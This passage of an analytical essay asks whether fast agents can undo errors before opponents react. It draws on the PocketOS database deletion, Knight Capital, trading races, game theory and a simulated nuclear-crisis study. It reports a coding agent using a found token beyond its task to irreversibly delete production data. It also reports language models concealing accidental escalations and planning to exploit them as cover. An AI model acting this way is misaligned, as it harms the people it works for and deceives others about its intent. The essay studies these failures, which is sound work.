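### PocketOS: nine seconds and three days

An AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, published his account about a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

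The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test environment, it ran into a problem with its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. In an unrelated file it found an access token, which Crane had created for managing web domains but which also permitted deletions. In nine seconds, a single call to Railway's API deleted the volume that held the production database, along with the backups Railway kept in the same place.

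When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action. If the explanation is right, the error was a false belief, which the agent could have found before the deletion by checking which environments used the volume.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had meanwhile restored a three-month-old backup, which let its customers work but lacked any bookings or accounts from those three months. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

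Early reports do not cover the data's recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full, and reproduces Crane's confirmation of 27 April. Reversing the nine-second deletion therefore took about three days.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's own explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, and the customer could undo it until then. When a program requested the same deletion through the programming interface, it took effect at once and the customer could not undo it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

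Another Railway user had discovered the difference before Crane. In *Postgress volume lost*, posted on Railway's help forum on 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same interface. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent and that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. PocketOS's recovery suggests that "permanent" meant customers could not undo the deletion themselves, though a copy might survive. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and the agent's call had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

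A faster agent would not have shortened those three days, because the recovery depended on a copy that the agent couldn't reach and on people at another company. Restoring the system also could not undo the effect on the rental companies, which had already spent their Saturday on emergency work.

### Knight Capital: forty-five minutes of unwanted trades

Railway could restore the database without anyone else giving something up. Reversing a trade is harder because the other party owns what it bought. Knight Capital, a US broker, faced this problem on 1 August 2012, when its ordinary trading software failed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

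Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and should have stopped once those had filled the order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had not retested the function, so it never stopped. Within about 45 minutes, it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

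Knight had evidence of the error. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the old function. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts. Another part of its software detected that the customers' orders were complete but didn't send this information to the servers. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop the trading.

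By the end of the 45 minutes, Knight held $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short, which it would have to buy back. At the average pace, the total would have passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic stop at $2 million would have prevented nearly all of the damage. The case is good evidence for fast automatic checks, although it is often cited as a warning about fast machines.

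Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the firm remained connected to the market. In the usual account, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. If so, restoring the previous version, the standard remedy for a bad installation, made matters worse because that version contained the fault. Restoring a checkpoint can likewise fail to undo an error if the saved state already contains it.

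Stopping the orders did not reverse the trades. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). It cancelled trades in only six of them, and only those at prices at least 30% away from the opening price. Knight's counterparties kept the rest. *SEC* (2012), a notice by the law firm CMS, quotes SEC chair Mary Schapiro as saying that clear rules on which trades the exchanges could break had given the market certainty. This is a good reason to let most errors stand, because nobody could safely resell a share they had just bought if an exchange cancelled every trade that someone regretted.

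Knight therefore had to compensate by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. The next day Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had closed its entire position at a loss of about $440 million before tax, and the SEC later put the loss at more than $460 million. The loss was about seven cents for every dollar of unwanted position. Knight's own trades had increased it. In 37 of the stocks, they accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so Knight was often buying at prices that its own orders had pushed up.

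Each further minute of trading cost Knight about $10 million on average, so faster detection would have saved a lot of money by preventing later trades. But it would not have made the earlier trades reversible. Knight could at least pay to get out of its positions, because shares have a market price and its counterparties had no reason to see a trade as hostile. A government might well see it as hostile if the defender blocked its network.

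## When an opponent reacts before the correction

By the time Knight's staff stopped the faulty software, other traders already owned the shares it had sold. The counterargument's fourth premise is that an agent undoes its errors before anyone else acts on them. A *foreclosed correction* is one that comes too late because another party has already acted on the error. If a rival responds to a defender's mistaken block by cutting off one of the defender's networks, the defender can lift the block, but the countermeasure stays in place.

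### A race between two delays

The defender needs time to detect the error and reverse it, and the rival needs time to observe the block and respond. Both delays begin when the block goes up, so the correction comes first if

detection time + reversal time < observation time + response time

Suppose the defender would lift a wrong block after 30 minutes and the rival would respond after 60. If both become a hundred times faster, the defender would lift the block after 18 seconds and the rival would respond after 36. Dividing both times by the same number doesn't change which is shorter, so the defender still acts first.

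In practice both delays vary. A simple way to model this is to let the correction arrive at random at a rate of m per hour and the reaction at a rate of q per hour. In any short interval, the chances of the two events are in the ratio of m to q, so the correction comes first with probability

m/(m + q)

If the correction takes 30 minutes on average and the opponent's reaction takes 60, m is 2, q is 1, and the correction comes first two-thirds of the time. If both sides become a hundred times faster, the probability is 200/(200 + 100), which is still two-thirds. Under this model, the correction would have to be 99 times as fast as the opponent's reaction on average to come first 99% of the time.

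Speed doesn't change the odds that the rival reacts to a given error before the defender corrects it, but a faster defender makes more errors per hour. The table uses the earlier defender, which makes 10 decisions an hour at normal speed and gets 1% of them wrong. It assumes that the rival notices every error and would respond unless the defender corrected it first.

| | Errors per hour | Average time to correct | Average time to react | Correction comes first | Foreclosed corrections per hour |
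|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 0.1 | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 67% | 0.03 |
| Both 100 times faster | 10 | 18 seconds | 36 seconds | 67% | 3.3 |
| Only the defender faster | 10 | 18 seconds | 60 minutes | 99.5% | 0.05 |
| Only the rival faster | 0.1 | 30 minutes | 36 seconds | 2% | 0.1 |

When both sides speed up, the rival prevents a correction every 18 minutes instead of every 30 hours. When only the defender speeds up, it makes a hundred times as many errors but corrects nearly all of them in time, so the rival prevents corrections hardly more often than before. The second case best fits the counterargument.

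The last row suggests that a defender need not always match a fast rival's speed. A slow defender loses 98% of its races against a fast rival, but it suffers far fewer foreclosed corrections than a fast defender because it makes so few errors. However, it also makes only a hundredth as many decisions, so it may miss real attacks. And if the number of errors depends on how many scans arrive rather than on the defender's speed, matching the rival's speed cuts foreclosed corrections from about 0.1 to 0.03 an hour.

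### When only the computing gets faster

The cancellation requires every delay to shrink by the same factor. Faster hardware shortens computing time but not waiting time, so it can change whether the correction or the opponent's reaction comes first. The numbers in these two examples are illustrative.

In Example A, the defender needs 60 seconds of computing and then waits 20 seconds for a second sensor. Its rival needs 120 seconds of computing and 5 seconds of waiting while it records traffic. In Example B, the defender needs 60 seconds of computing and 5 seconds of waiting. Its rival computes a response in 10 seconds, and then an officer takes 30 seconds to approve it.

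| | Time to correct | Time to react | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A, normal speed | 60 + 20 = 80 s | 120 + 5 = 125 s | Correction |
| Example A, computing 100 times faster | 0.6 + 20 = 20.6 s | 1.2 + 5 = 6.2 s | Reaction |
| Example B, normal speed | 60 + 5 = 65 s | 10 + 30 = 40 s | Reaction |
| Example B, computing 100 times faster | 0.6 + 5 = 5.6 s | 0.1 + 30 = 30.1 s | Correction |

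The order changes well before computing is a hundred times faster. The two sides tie at 35 seconds when computing is four times faster in Example A and twice as fast in Example B. At higher speeds, the defender loses in Example A and wins in Example B. Once computing takes almost no time, the side that waits less comes first.

A faster computer therefore helps the defender in Example B and hurts it in Example A. The benefit in Example B also depends on the rival requiring an officer's approval before it reacts. If the rival drops that step, it reacts in 0.1 seconds, long before the defender's evidence arrives. The defender can improve its position by getting evidence sooner, for instance straight from a sensor instead of through another agency.

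Some waiting remains even where firms have spent heavily to eliminate delays. Maciejewski's *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) measured more than a year of price data from CME, a Chicago futures exchange. The exchange sent at most one packet of data about every 7.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), while a trading firm's receiver could update its record of prices in about one microsecond. If a firm needs the third packet of a burst to recognize that a price is out of date, it has to wait at least about 15 microseconds after the first, and a faster processor can't shorten that wait.

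### Stale quotes

Exchanges also provide the best data on races between a correction and an opponent's reaction. A market maker is a firm that offers to buy and sell a share at prices it posts in advance. Suppose it offers to sell at £10.01, and then news raises the share's value to £10.05. Its offer is now a stale quote, a price that doesn't reflect the latest information. The firm sends a cancellation while other traders send orders to buy at the old price, a practice called sniping. The exchange handles these messages one at a time, and if it handles a sniper's order before the cancellation, the firm sells a share for 4 pence less than it is worth.

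*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) analyzes what happens when N equally fast firms see the news at the same moment. One firm owns the stale quote, and the other N − 1 try to trade against it before the owner cancels it. Their messages reach the exchange together, and each is equally likely to be processed first. The owner therefore cancels in time with probability 1/N, which is 50% with two firms and 10% with ten.

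The race formula gives the same answer. If each of the N − 1 snipers reacts at the same rate m as the owner corrects, the correction comes first with probability m/(m + (N − 1)m), which is 1/N. Speed cancels out again, so the probability depends only on the number of opponents. An agent as fast as each of its opponents still loses most races if it has more than one opponent.

Refusing to compete on speed doesn't protect a firm either. In an extension of the model, snipers always beat a slower owner. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on trading, describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm pays to be fast and investors bear the cost through worse prices.

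An earlier draft of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* tests whether these opportunities disappear as the whole market gets faster. It compares a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, traded in Chicago, with a fund that tracks the same index in New York. When the price of one jumps, the other's price is briefly out of date. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per contract, apart from a rise in the 2008 financial crisis. The draft leaves out opportunities shorter than 4 milliseconds because light takes that long to travel between the two cities.

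Traders became about fourteen times faster, but a stale price cost its owner no less than before, as the model predicts. The number of opportunities to exploit stale prices rose and fell with the size of the day's price movements, not with the traders' speed, because news made the prices stale and faster computers don't produce more news. When outside events cause the errors, faster competition therefore doesn't necessarily mean that opponents will act before more of them can be corrected.

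### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market records leave out orders that came too late, so they don't reveal a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used records that include these failed orders. The records contain all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange sent each other about shares in 350 large British companies on 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

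The study counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same share at the same price. At least one had to try to take the quote, at least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The second message also had to arrive so soon after the first that its sender could not have seen the first one's result. This window averaged about 200 microseconds.

About 71,000 of these races to take or cancel a quote occurred each day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, although the median margin was 46 microseconds and the mean was 79. In about 4% of races, the later message won because the exchange processed the messages out of order. Among the 100 largest companies, attempts to take the quote won about 90% of races and cancellations won about 10%.

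Owners who tried to cancel seem to have done nearly as well as snipers, even though cancellations won only 10% of races. The average race contained 0.40 attempts to cancel and 3.07 attempts to take. Dividing each type's share of wins by its number of attempts gives a success rate of about 25% for cancelling and 29% for taking. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover slightly different races. Both rates are also close to the 1/N result, which is about 30% for the average of 3.3 participants per race.

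Owners lost mainly because they didn't try to cancel during the race, which they did in only 19% of cases. The six firms that won the most races tried 35% of the time when their own quotes were at stake, the others tried less than 8% of the time, and the most active single firm tried 66% of the time. Aquilina and colleagues guess that the rest noticed too late. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to report a result, so an owner that learned of the problem from that report had usually lost already.

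This supports part of the counterargument. Cancelling a quote takes only one message, so detection was the slow step, and the fastest firms were far more likely to detect the problem in time to cancel. But when they failed, their speed hardly reduced the damage. In races, the six fastest firms lost about 1.7 pence for every £100 of their quotes that others took, compared with 1.9 pence for everyone else.

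### What differs in a conflict

The 10% is the share of races that owners win, not the share of stale quotes they rescue. If an owner cancels before anyone tries to take its quote, no message fails, so the event doesn't count as a race. Suppose news makes 1,000 quotes stale, owners cancel 900 of them unopposed, and the other 100 lead to races, of which owners win 10. Owners have rescued 91% of their stale quotes, but the race data show only 10%. The data also leave out quotes that a sniper takes without competition. Because they cover only close contests, nobody can use them to calculate how often fast correction works overall.

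The average race was also worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues point out that firms can easily treat such losses as a cost of doing business, so some may not have bothered to build a quicker way to cancel. The Richmond Fed says firms cover the risk by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. A state can't charge its rival in advance for mistakes, and a single error that the rival acts on before it is corrected could do the state far more harm than a £2 loss. A state therefore has more reason than a trader to detect its errors quickly.

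A more basic difference is that a quote goes stale because of news, which the owner and the snipers see at about the same time, whereas after an error one side usually has a head start. The defender can catch a slip, such as a rule that blocks the wrong addresses, before anyone outside knows what it intended. But if it mistakes a harmless scan for an attack, the rival already knows the scan was harmless, while the defender may have to wait for evidence. The defender therefore starts behind on the false beliefs that are hardest to detect.

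Traders can also expose themselves to faster opponents when there is no news. *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* (Kuhle, 2022) considers an investor in Albany who sends half of a large order to New York and half to Chicago at the same moment. The New York half takes 51 milliseconds on average and the Chicago half takes 103, but the times vary from one order to the next. If one half arrives more than 4 milliseconds before the other, a fast trader can see it, buy at the second exchange and resell to the investor at a higher price. Kuhle calculated that this would be possible for about 96% of such orders. Even an investor who noticed the problem at once would struggle to cancel the late half, because the cancellation would have to follow it over the same slow connection.

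A sniping order that arrives after the stale quote is gone does no harm. More than 90% of the sniping attempts in London were orders that the exchange cancels automatically if it can't fill them at once. *Latency and Liquidity Risk* (2019) emphasizes that delays affect both sides of a trade, since owners can't be sure of withdrawing a stale quote in time and takers often aim at a quote that is already gone. In a conflict, by contrast, a countermeasure still takes effect even if the block it responds to is no longer there.

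The defender therefore has to finish earlier than the race model implies, because the rival has to notice that traffic has resumed before it commits to a response. Suppose the defender lifts the block after 18 seconds, and the rival takes 5 seconds to notice but commits to a response after 20. The rival would not notice the correction until 23 seconds, 3 seconds too late to prevent the response, even though the block was lifted 2 seconds before the rival committed. A rival could avoid this by checking, just before it acts, whether the block is still up.

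The table compares a stale quote with two errors that a network defender could make: the mistaken block, and leaving open a port (an entry point for connections) that it meant to close.

| | Stale quote | Mistaken block | Port left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can recognize the error first | Everyone, at about the same time | The rival, which knows what its scan was for | The defender, if it rereads its own rules |
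| Who can react | Every fast trader | Mainly the rival | Anyone who scans the network |
| What reacting brings | A small, immediate profit | No direct gain, perhaps deterrence | Access to the network |
| What a late reaction does | Nothing | Harms the defender anyway | Nothing, because the port is closed |

The open port is the closest match to a stale quote. Several intruders may be looking for an open port, each would gain by getting in first, and the defender's chance of closing it in time falls with every additional intruder. The mistaken block usually involves only one opponent, but that opponent may do harm even if it reacts after the correction.

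### Opponents who wait, overlook the error or let it pass

Snipers look for stale quotes all day and profit from every one they catch, but a rival state may not react to an error at all. If s is the share of errors that it notices and would act on, then

foreclosed corrections per hour = errors per hour × s × q/(m + q)

When both sides are fast, the table of races gives 3.3 foreclosed corrections an hour with s = 1 and one every ten hours with s = 0.03.

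A rival can act only on errors that it sees. A wrong entry in the defender's private records affects nobody outside until the defender acts on it. A block stops the rival's traffic, but if the rival's staff read their connection reports once an hour, they may not notice an 18-second gap, and if they do, they will probably attribute it to an ordinary fault.

A rival that does notice may wait to see whether the block was deliberate. This gives the defender more time. Fast correction is most valuable in this case, because a block that disappears within seconds looks less deliberate. But an opponent can also delay its visible reaction to keep an advantage. An intruder that finds the open port can create a second way in and leave it unused for months. The defender closes the port, sees no sign of an attack and concludes that it corrected the error in time, although the intruder can still get in.

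Some opponents may prefer not to exploit an error, and even in a market this can benefit them. *To snipe or not to snipe, that is the question!* (2019) models traders who can choose how often to snipe, and finds that everyone does better when they informally agree to snipe less. Such restraint is probably easier to sustain when every party expects to make errors of its own. In London, four of the six fastest firms won 54% of the races but had posted only 11% of the quotes that traders took in those races, so they had little need for others to show restraint. Two governments with similar systems are both likely to make mistakes, but each could still worry that if it ignored every short block, the other would start imposing them on purpose.

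Writers on automated war disagree about how much of this slack will last. Scharre argued in Foreign Policy (2018) that a "flash war" would be far worse than a flash crash, because regulators can halt trading in a stock but battlefields have no such fail-safe. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, also compares flash wars to flash crashes. In terms of the race, they fear that automation will raise both s and q.

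*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) is more skeptical, joking that war "at machine speed" will always be ten years away. It observes that armed forces have come to depend more on information systems while their coordination problems have grown. If this continues, a state will spend most of its reaction time waiting, and a defender that corrects an error in seconds will nearly always do so before an opponent reacts. Scharre himself told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades for the pace of war to strain or exceed human abilities.

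Recent events partly support both sides. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without human direction, but OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to them. The answer probably also depends on the kind of conflict. A missile's flight time gives a government some time to check a warning, whereas the timing of an automated countermeasure in cyberspace depends mostly on how quickly the rival decides. A fast exchange in cyberspace could still cause a slower crisis, for example if an automated countermeasure disrupted a missile-warning system.

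Requiring human approval adds time, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the error before approving the action. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three US military officers, wrote a fictional history of a flash war between the United States and China. In their story, neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange without ever being sure what caused the war. The story describes how a war could escalate to nuclear use without a machine making the final decision, though it isn't evidence that this is likely.

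Competition may nevertheless push states to remove the approval step. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for the podcast, cites Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but faster. Against such a competitor, the slack that protects a defender largely disappears. A system that automatically answers every block within a second has an s close to 1, even if it can't tell a mistake from an attack. A correction after 18 seconds always comes too late to prevent its response.

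## Correcting an error the opponent has already answered

If a rival retaliates against a mistaken block before the defender lifts it, the defender must decide whether to retaliate in turn. If it does, the two sides may keep retaliating long after the original mistake is gone. A fast agent might end the exchange early by ceasing to retaliate or by admitting its mistake.

### How one misfire echoes

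Game theorists study this problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player who means to cooperate sometimes defects by accident. One well-known strategy, *tit-for-tat*, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

Suppose governments A and B each decide every round whether to block the other's traffic. In round 2, A's system blocks B's traffic by mistake. The table shows what follows if both play tit-for-tat and if both play a variant called contrite tit-for-tat.

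| Round | A, tit-for-tat | B, tit-for-tat | A, contrite | B, contrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| 2 | Blocks by accident | Open | Blocks by accident | Open |
| 3 | Open | Blocks | Open | Blocks |
| 4 | Blocks | Open | Open | Open |
| 5 | Open | Blocks | Open | Open |

Under tit-for-tat, the two sides take turns blocking each other until another misfire interrupts the pattern. That misfire may end the blocking, but it is just as likely to leave both sides blocking in every round. If misfires are rare and affect both sides equally often, each side blocks in half of all rounds over the long run. Making misfires rarer only delays this outcome.

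Faster rounds make the echo of retaliation worse if it ends only when people intervene. Suppose officials notice the exchange and stop it after an hour. With one-minute rounds, the two sides will have retaliated about 60 times by then, whereas with day-long rounds they won't have retaliated yet.

### Forgiving a defection or accepting the answer to it

*Generous tit-for-tat* forgives each defection with probability g and otherwise retaliates. After an accident, the first retaliation happens with probability 1 − g, the second with probability (1 − g)², and so on. The expected number of further retaliations is therefore

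(1 − g) + (1 − g)² + … = (1 − g)/g

With g = 1/3, this is two retaliations, whether a round lasts a day or a millisecond. Faster players finish them sooner, which reduces only the harm that grows with time.

The formula assumes that each retaliation is as damaging as the act it answers. If each is 20% more damaging, the retaliations together do, on average, four times as much damage as the original accident. If each is 50% more damaging, the expected total damage is infinite, even though every exchange eventually ends.

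More forgiveness ends an exchange of retaliations sooner, but it also encourages cheating. Suppose cooperating takes c points from a player and gives the other player b. A player who defects once keeps c points, then loses b if the other retaliates. If g is the chance that the other player forgives a defection, patient players have no reason to cheat only if (1 − g) × b is at least c, so g can be at most 1 − c/b. At that limit, an accidental defection leads to c/(b − c) retaliations on average. If cooperating takes 2 points, this average is two retaliations when it gives the other player 3 points and one-third of a retaliation when it gives 8. Players can therefore end an exchange sooner without encouraging cheating when b is larger relative to c.

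Under *contrite tit-for-tat*, which Robert Boyd analyzed in 1989, a player whose own move misfired accepts one retaliation without answering it, and both sides then return to cooperation, as in the table. Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the two remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, simulations and theory. Generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to misfires. Among players who had adapted, contrition was even better at restoring cooperation quickly.

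Contrition works only if the player at fault knows it is at fault. Suppose A leaves B's traffic alone, but B's sensors wrongly report a block, and B blocks A in retaliation. A knows it did nothing, so it treats B's block as unprovoked and blocks B in return. B thinks its own block was justified, so it treats A's block as a new offense, and they are back in the endless exchange. Generosity can still end this exchange, because it doesn't depend on who was at fault.

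The defender that mistook a harmless scan for an attack made the same kind of error as B. Contrition can't help until new evidence shows the defender that the scan was harmless, but it can help immediately with a slip, such as a rule that blocks the wrong addresses.

If the defender can find its error, but not in time to prevent the rival's countermeasure, then under contrition it has a second, easier deadline. It only has to recognize the error before it answers the countermeasure. If the rival reacts after 5 seconds and the defender needs 18 seconds to find the error, the defender has to hold its answer for 13 seconds. Waiting is risky if the countermeasure is actually an attack, so a faster check helps by shortening the wait.

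### What people do when moves misfire

People handle accidental moves better than tit-for-tat does. For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas at a Harvard laboratory. In the main version, a computer reversed each chosen move with a probability of one in eight, and all players knew this rate. The computer notified players when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed their partner's.

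The table covers games in which cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost.

| | No misfires | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Cooperative moves overall | 78% | 82% | 59% |

Many players explained afterward that they had assumed a first defection was an error. Players using the most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before responding. This leniency seems to have prevented any loss of cooperation when one move in 16 misfired, but it didn't fully make up for the misfires when the rate was one in eight.

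These decisions took 1.3 seconds on average, so leniency doesn't require long deliberation, and a machine could follow the same rule much faster. But leniency depended on how much cooperation was worth. When cooperating gave the partner just 1.5 times what it cost the player, fewer than a third of players kept cooperating after a first defection.

Leniency also leaves a player open to exploitation. A player who retaliates only after two defections in a row never punishes a partner who defects every other round. Some players reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partner would mistake the defections for errors, but this strategy was too rare to show up in the statistical estimates.

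Rival governments have less reason to be lenient than these players did, because they don't know how often each other's systems misfire and may gain little from cooperating.

### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

Language models did much worse in an experiment where they had to deal with accidents. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed.

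Accidents could happen once a model chose to announce that it was considering nuclear weapons, or took a more extreme action. The simulation then had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, of replacing the chosen action with one that was one to three steps more escalatory. The opponent saw only the resulting action, but the simulation told the affected model that the escalation was accidental and prompted it to consider telling the opponent.

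Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns. No model ever told its opponent that an act had been unintended. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 instead reasoned that it had a "madman" window, because the opponent might expect it to escalate unpredictably. Gemini planned to exploit the same impression of unpredictability, and Claude considered using an accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear move.

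Opponents took the accidents for deliberate acts. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 noted that Claude's announcements were unreliable but attributed this to a bias toward escalation. After another, Gemini concluded that Claude would break international norms to avoid looking weak.

This result is a problem for the counterargument because the models didn't have to detect anything. The simulation reported every accident to them immediately and correctly, which is better than any real check could do. The models failed afterward, when they decided how to respond.

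The models didn't make up for their silence with conciliatory actions either. They sometimes reduced their level of violence, but in 21 games no model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest action any model chose, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, accounted for 6.9% of choices.

In two games, an accident turned a move by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a campaign of several tactical strikes in the other. Both games ended on that turn, so the model had no chance to correct the error.

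### How much the simulation can show

The rules gave the models a reason not to admit accidents. Territory decided the game, and the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained it, so an accident often benefited the side that had it, and admitting the accident would not have improved that side's score. The network defender gains nothing from a mistaken block, so it should have less reason to hide one.

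The opponents also had no evidence that an action was accidental. Each model saw a record of its opponent's last five announcements and actions. If a nuclear-level action went far beyond the announcement, the record labeled it a major escalation beyond stated intent, whether it was an accident or a deliberate deception. The action then stayed in a separate memory of betrayals for ten turns or more, although its weight fell by about 15% a turn.

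Opponents had good reason to suspect that an unannounced escalation by Claude was deliberate, and this was usually the better guess. Claude went beyond its announcements in 60% to 70% of its moves at the middle and upper levels of escalation, while the probability of an accident was at most 15%. Payne, however, describes the opponents' reading as the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character rather than their circumstances. A state that regularly bluffs also gives its opponents reason to treat a real mistake as deliberate.

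The sample is small, the games used one basic prompt design, and newer models have replaced all three models. Zero admissions in 46 accidents is still informative. If the accidents were independent, models that admit more than about 6% of their accidents would have had at least a 95% chance of admitting one of these. Accidents within the same game are not independent, and counting each of the 18 games as a single trial raises the 6% figure to about 15%.

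Differences between individual games are less reliable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. Each model answered each question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched on only 43% of the questions about escalation, so a replay of one of Payne's crises could easily have gone differently.

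Jensen and colleagues discuss Payne's study, but their single questions included no accidents and no opponent who could respond, so they did not replicate it. No one else appears to have repeated the accident test.

The experiment also didn't vary how long the models had to think. Some games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, but this changed what a losing side stood to lose by waiting, not the time available for each decision. And because no model admitted an accident, nobody knows whether an opponent would have believed the admission. A better test would reward both sides for avoiding war, vary the time the models have to think, and let them offer evidence when they admit an accident.

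### The missile that landed in Pakistan

A real accident between two nuclear powers ended better. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile, widely identified as a BrahMos cruise missile, into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and flew for about seven minutes before landing near the town of Mian Channu, where it damaged property but killed nobody.

Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on 10 March. India admitted the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened. The Indian defense ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, called the incident deeply regrettable and said it had ordered an inquiry.

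Pakistan did not retaliate. It protested, asked why India had not informed it immediately, and demanded a joint investigation, which never took place. Bloomberg reported that month, citing unnamed people, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested something was wrong.

India's admission can't have prevented retaliation in the first two days, because Pakistan hadn't received it yet. But Pakistan had time to see that no warhead had exploded and no second missile had followed. A system that retaliated within seven minutes would have had almost none of this evidence.

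India's delay had no such benefit. India presumably knew about the launch within minutes, and a warning while the missile was still in the air would have reduced the danger. The incident therefore suggests that fast correction helps, but only when the opponent reacts slowly. If both sides had been equally quick, a warning would have had to reach Pakistan and persuade its leaders before the missile landed.

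The launch is a single case, and it happened during a fairly calm period. In May 2025, when India and Pakistan were exchanging missile strikes, Pakistan would have had much more reason to treat the same launch as an attack.

### Why a rival doubts an admission

A state that attacked on purpose can also say that it made a mistake, particularly if the attack failed or the response was stronger than it expected. Economists call such a claim, on its own, cheap talk, because the state gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it.

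In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) tested cheap talk in a game where moves sometimes misfired, by letting players state which move they had intended. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns from cooperating were high and reduced it when they were lower. They conclude that cheap talk can promote cooperation only if the players already have a selfish reason to cooperate. Two states in a conflict may not have such a reason.

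Proving that an error was accidental works much better than saying so. In *It's the thought that counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber let players see each other's real intentions. Cooperation then reached about the same level as in games without misfires, and most players responded only to the intentions, not the actual moves. So letting a rival verify that a block was accidental might prevent much of the damage to cooperation.

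Evidence short of proof can help too, if an honest state is more likely to produce it than a dishonest one.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance the block was an accident, or odds of 1 to 4. If 90% of states would admit an accident, and 60% of states that acted on purpose would claim one, the admission is 1.5 times as likely after an accident. It therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the chance of an accident only to 27%. Now suppose the defender also provides a decision record that 80% of honest states but only 10% of dishonest ones could produce. This multiplies the odds by eight and raises the chance to 75%.

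The table lists some evidence that a defender could offer and what limits its value.

| Evidence | Why it supports an accident | What weakens it | Does speed help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An admission before the rival complains or retaliates | An attacker would usually wait to see whether the act succeeds | An attacker could plan an early apology | Yes, if the defender finds the error in time |
| Lifting the block and accepting retaliation without answering | An attacker would give up what it gained | The attacker may already have what it wanted | Yes, for lifting the block |
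| Similar blocks on neutral networks | A faulty rule rarely affects only one rival | An attacker could block neutral networks as cover | Partly, since other parties have to confirm the blocks |
| A record of the decision, with proof of when the defender made it | The defender can't have invented the record afterward | An attacker could prepare a false record in advance | Yes, for releasing it, but the rival needs time to examine it |

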